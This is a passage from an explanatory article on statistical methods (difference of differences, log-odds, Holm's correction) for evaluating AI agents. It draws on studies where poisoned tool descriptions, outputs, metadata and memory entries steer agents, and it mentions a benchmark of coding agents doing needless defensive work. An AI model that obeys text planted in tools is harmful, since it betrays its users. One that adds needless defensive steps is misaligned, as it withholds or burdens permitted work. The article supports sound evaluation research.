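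In this controlled version, the five models that their makers advertise for agent work averaged −11.6 points, and five general-purpose models averaged −35.8. The gap of 24.2 points, again a difference of differences, means that the agent models in this sample discounted text in tools less. But the agent models ranged from +10.5 to −42.2, and an interval for the gap that treats the models as the independent units runs from about −3 to 51 points, so this is weak evidence about agent models in general.

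Syed and Yasaei also tested the gap in log-odds, which is sensible because the choice of scale can change which model appears more affected. If a poison raises one model's selection rate from 50% to 70% and another's from 5% to 15%, the first model has the larger increase in percentage points (20 against 10), but the second has the larger increase in odds (a factor of 3.4 against 2.3).

Another of their findings is less secure. Attacks in tool descriptions succeeded far more often than attacks in tool outputs (46.0% against 16.7% for the general-purpose models), and Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data. But the two rates come from separate groups of 50 and 24 cases. Adding back the published scores shows that the first group's text succeeded about 90% of the time in the user's message, and the second group's only about 43%. Moving the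 text into the tool therefore lowered success by 44.0 points for descriptions and 26.7 for outputs. For these models, the difference of differences points the other way. (For the agent models, it still supports the conclusion, with drops of 7.1 and 19.4 points.)

### Many models, many attacks

A tester who compares several models under several attacks will find some differences by luck. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

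Holm's correction, which McAllister and colleagues applied to their coding experiment, keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The tester sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest of *m* with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Here are four tests, two of them invented for this example:

| Test | *p* | Threshold | Result |
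|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, poisoned metadata | 0.00009 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Significant |
| Model X, poisoned tool output | 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Significant |
| Model Y, poisoned tool output | 0.03 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Not significant, so stop |
| Model Y, poisoned metadata | 0.064 | None | Not significant |

The third result would have counted as a finding if it had been the only test. The correction is valid however strongly the tests depend on each other, so it suits tests that share tasks. None of these four tests compares X with Y. The correction should also include tests of the differences of differences. Their number grows quickly, since ten models make 45 pairs for each attack.

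Sehwag and colleagues' main table contains 29 *p*-values, 22 of them below 0.05. With Holm's correction across the whole table, 19 remain significant, including all nine increases in the main comparison. The three that lose significance have uncorrected *p*-values of 0.010, 0.024 and 0.033.

A correction for multiple comparisons should cover every test the tester planned to draw conclusions from, and no others. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which measures needless defensive work by coding agents, corrects across the eight agent set-ups it compares. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks on agent memory, corrects across 108 comparisons. Only ten were significant, and in those ten, nearly every group of 40 runs had either no successful attacks or 40. With 108 tests, the strictest threshold is 0.00046. To meet it, a paired test would need at least 13 discordant pairs, all in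 the same direction, compared with six if it were the only test.
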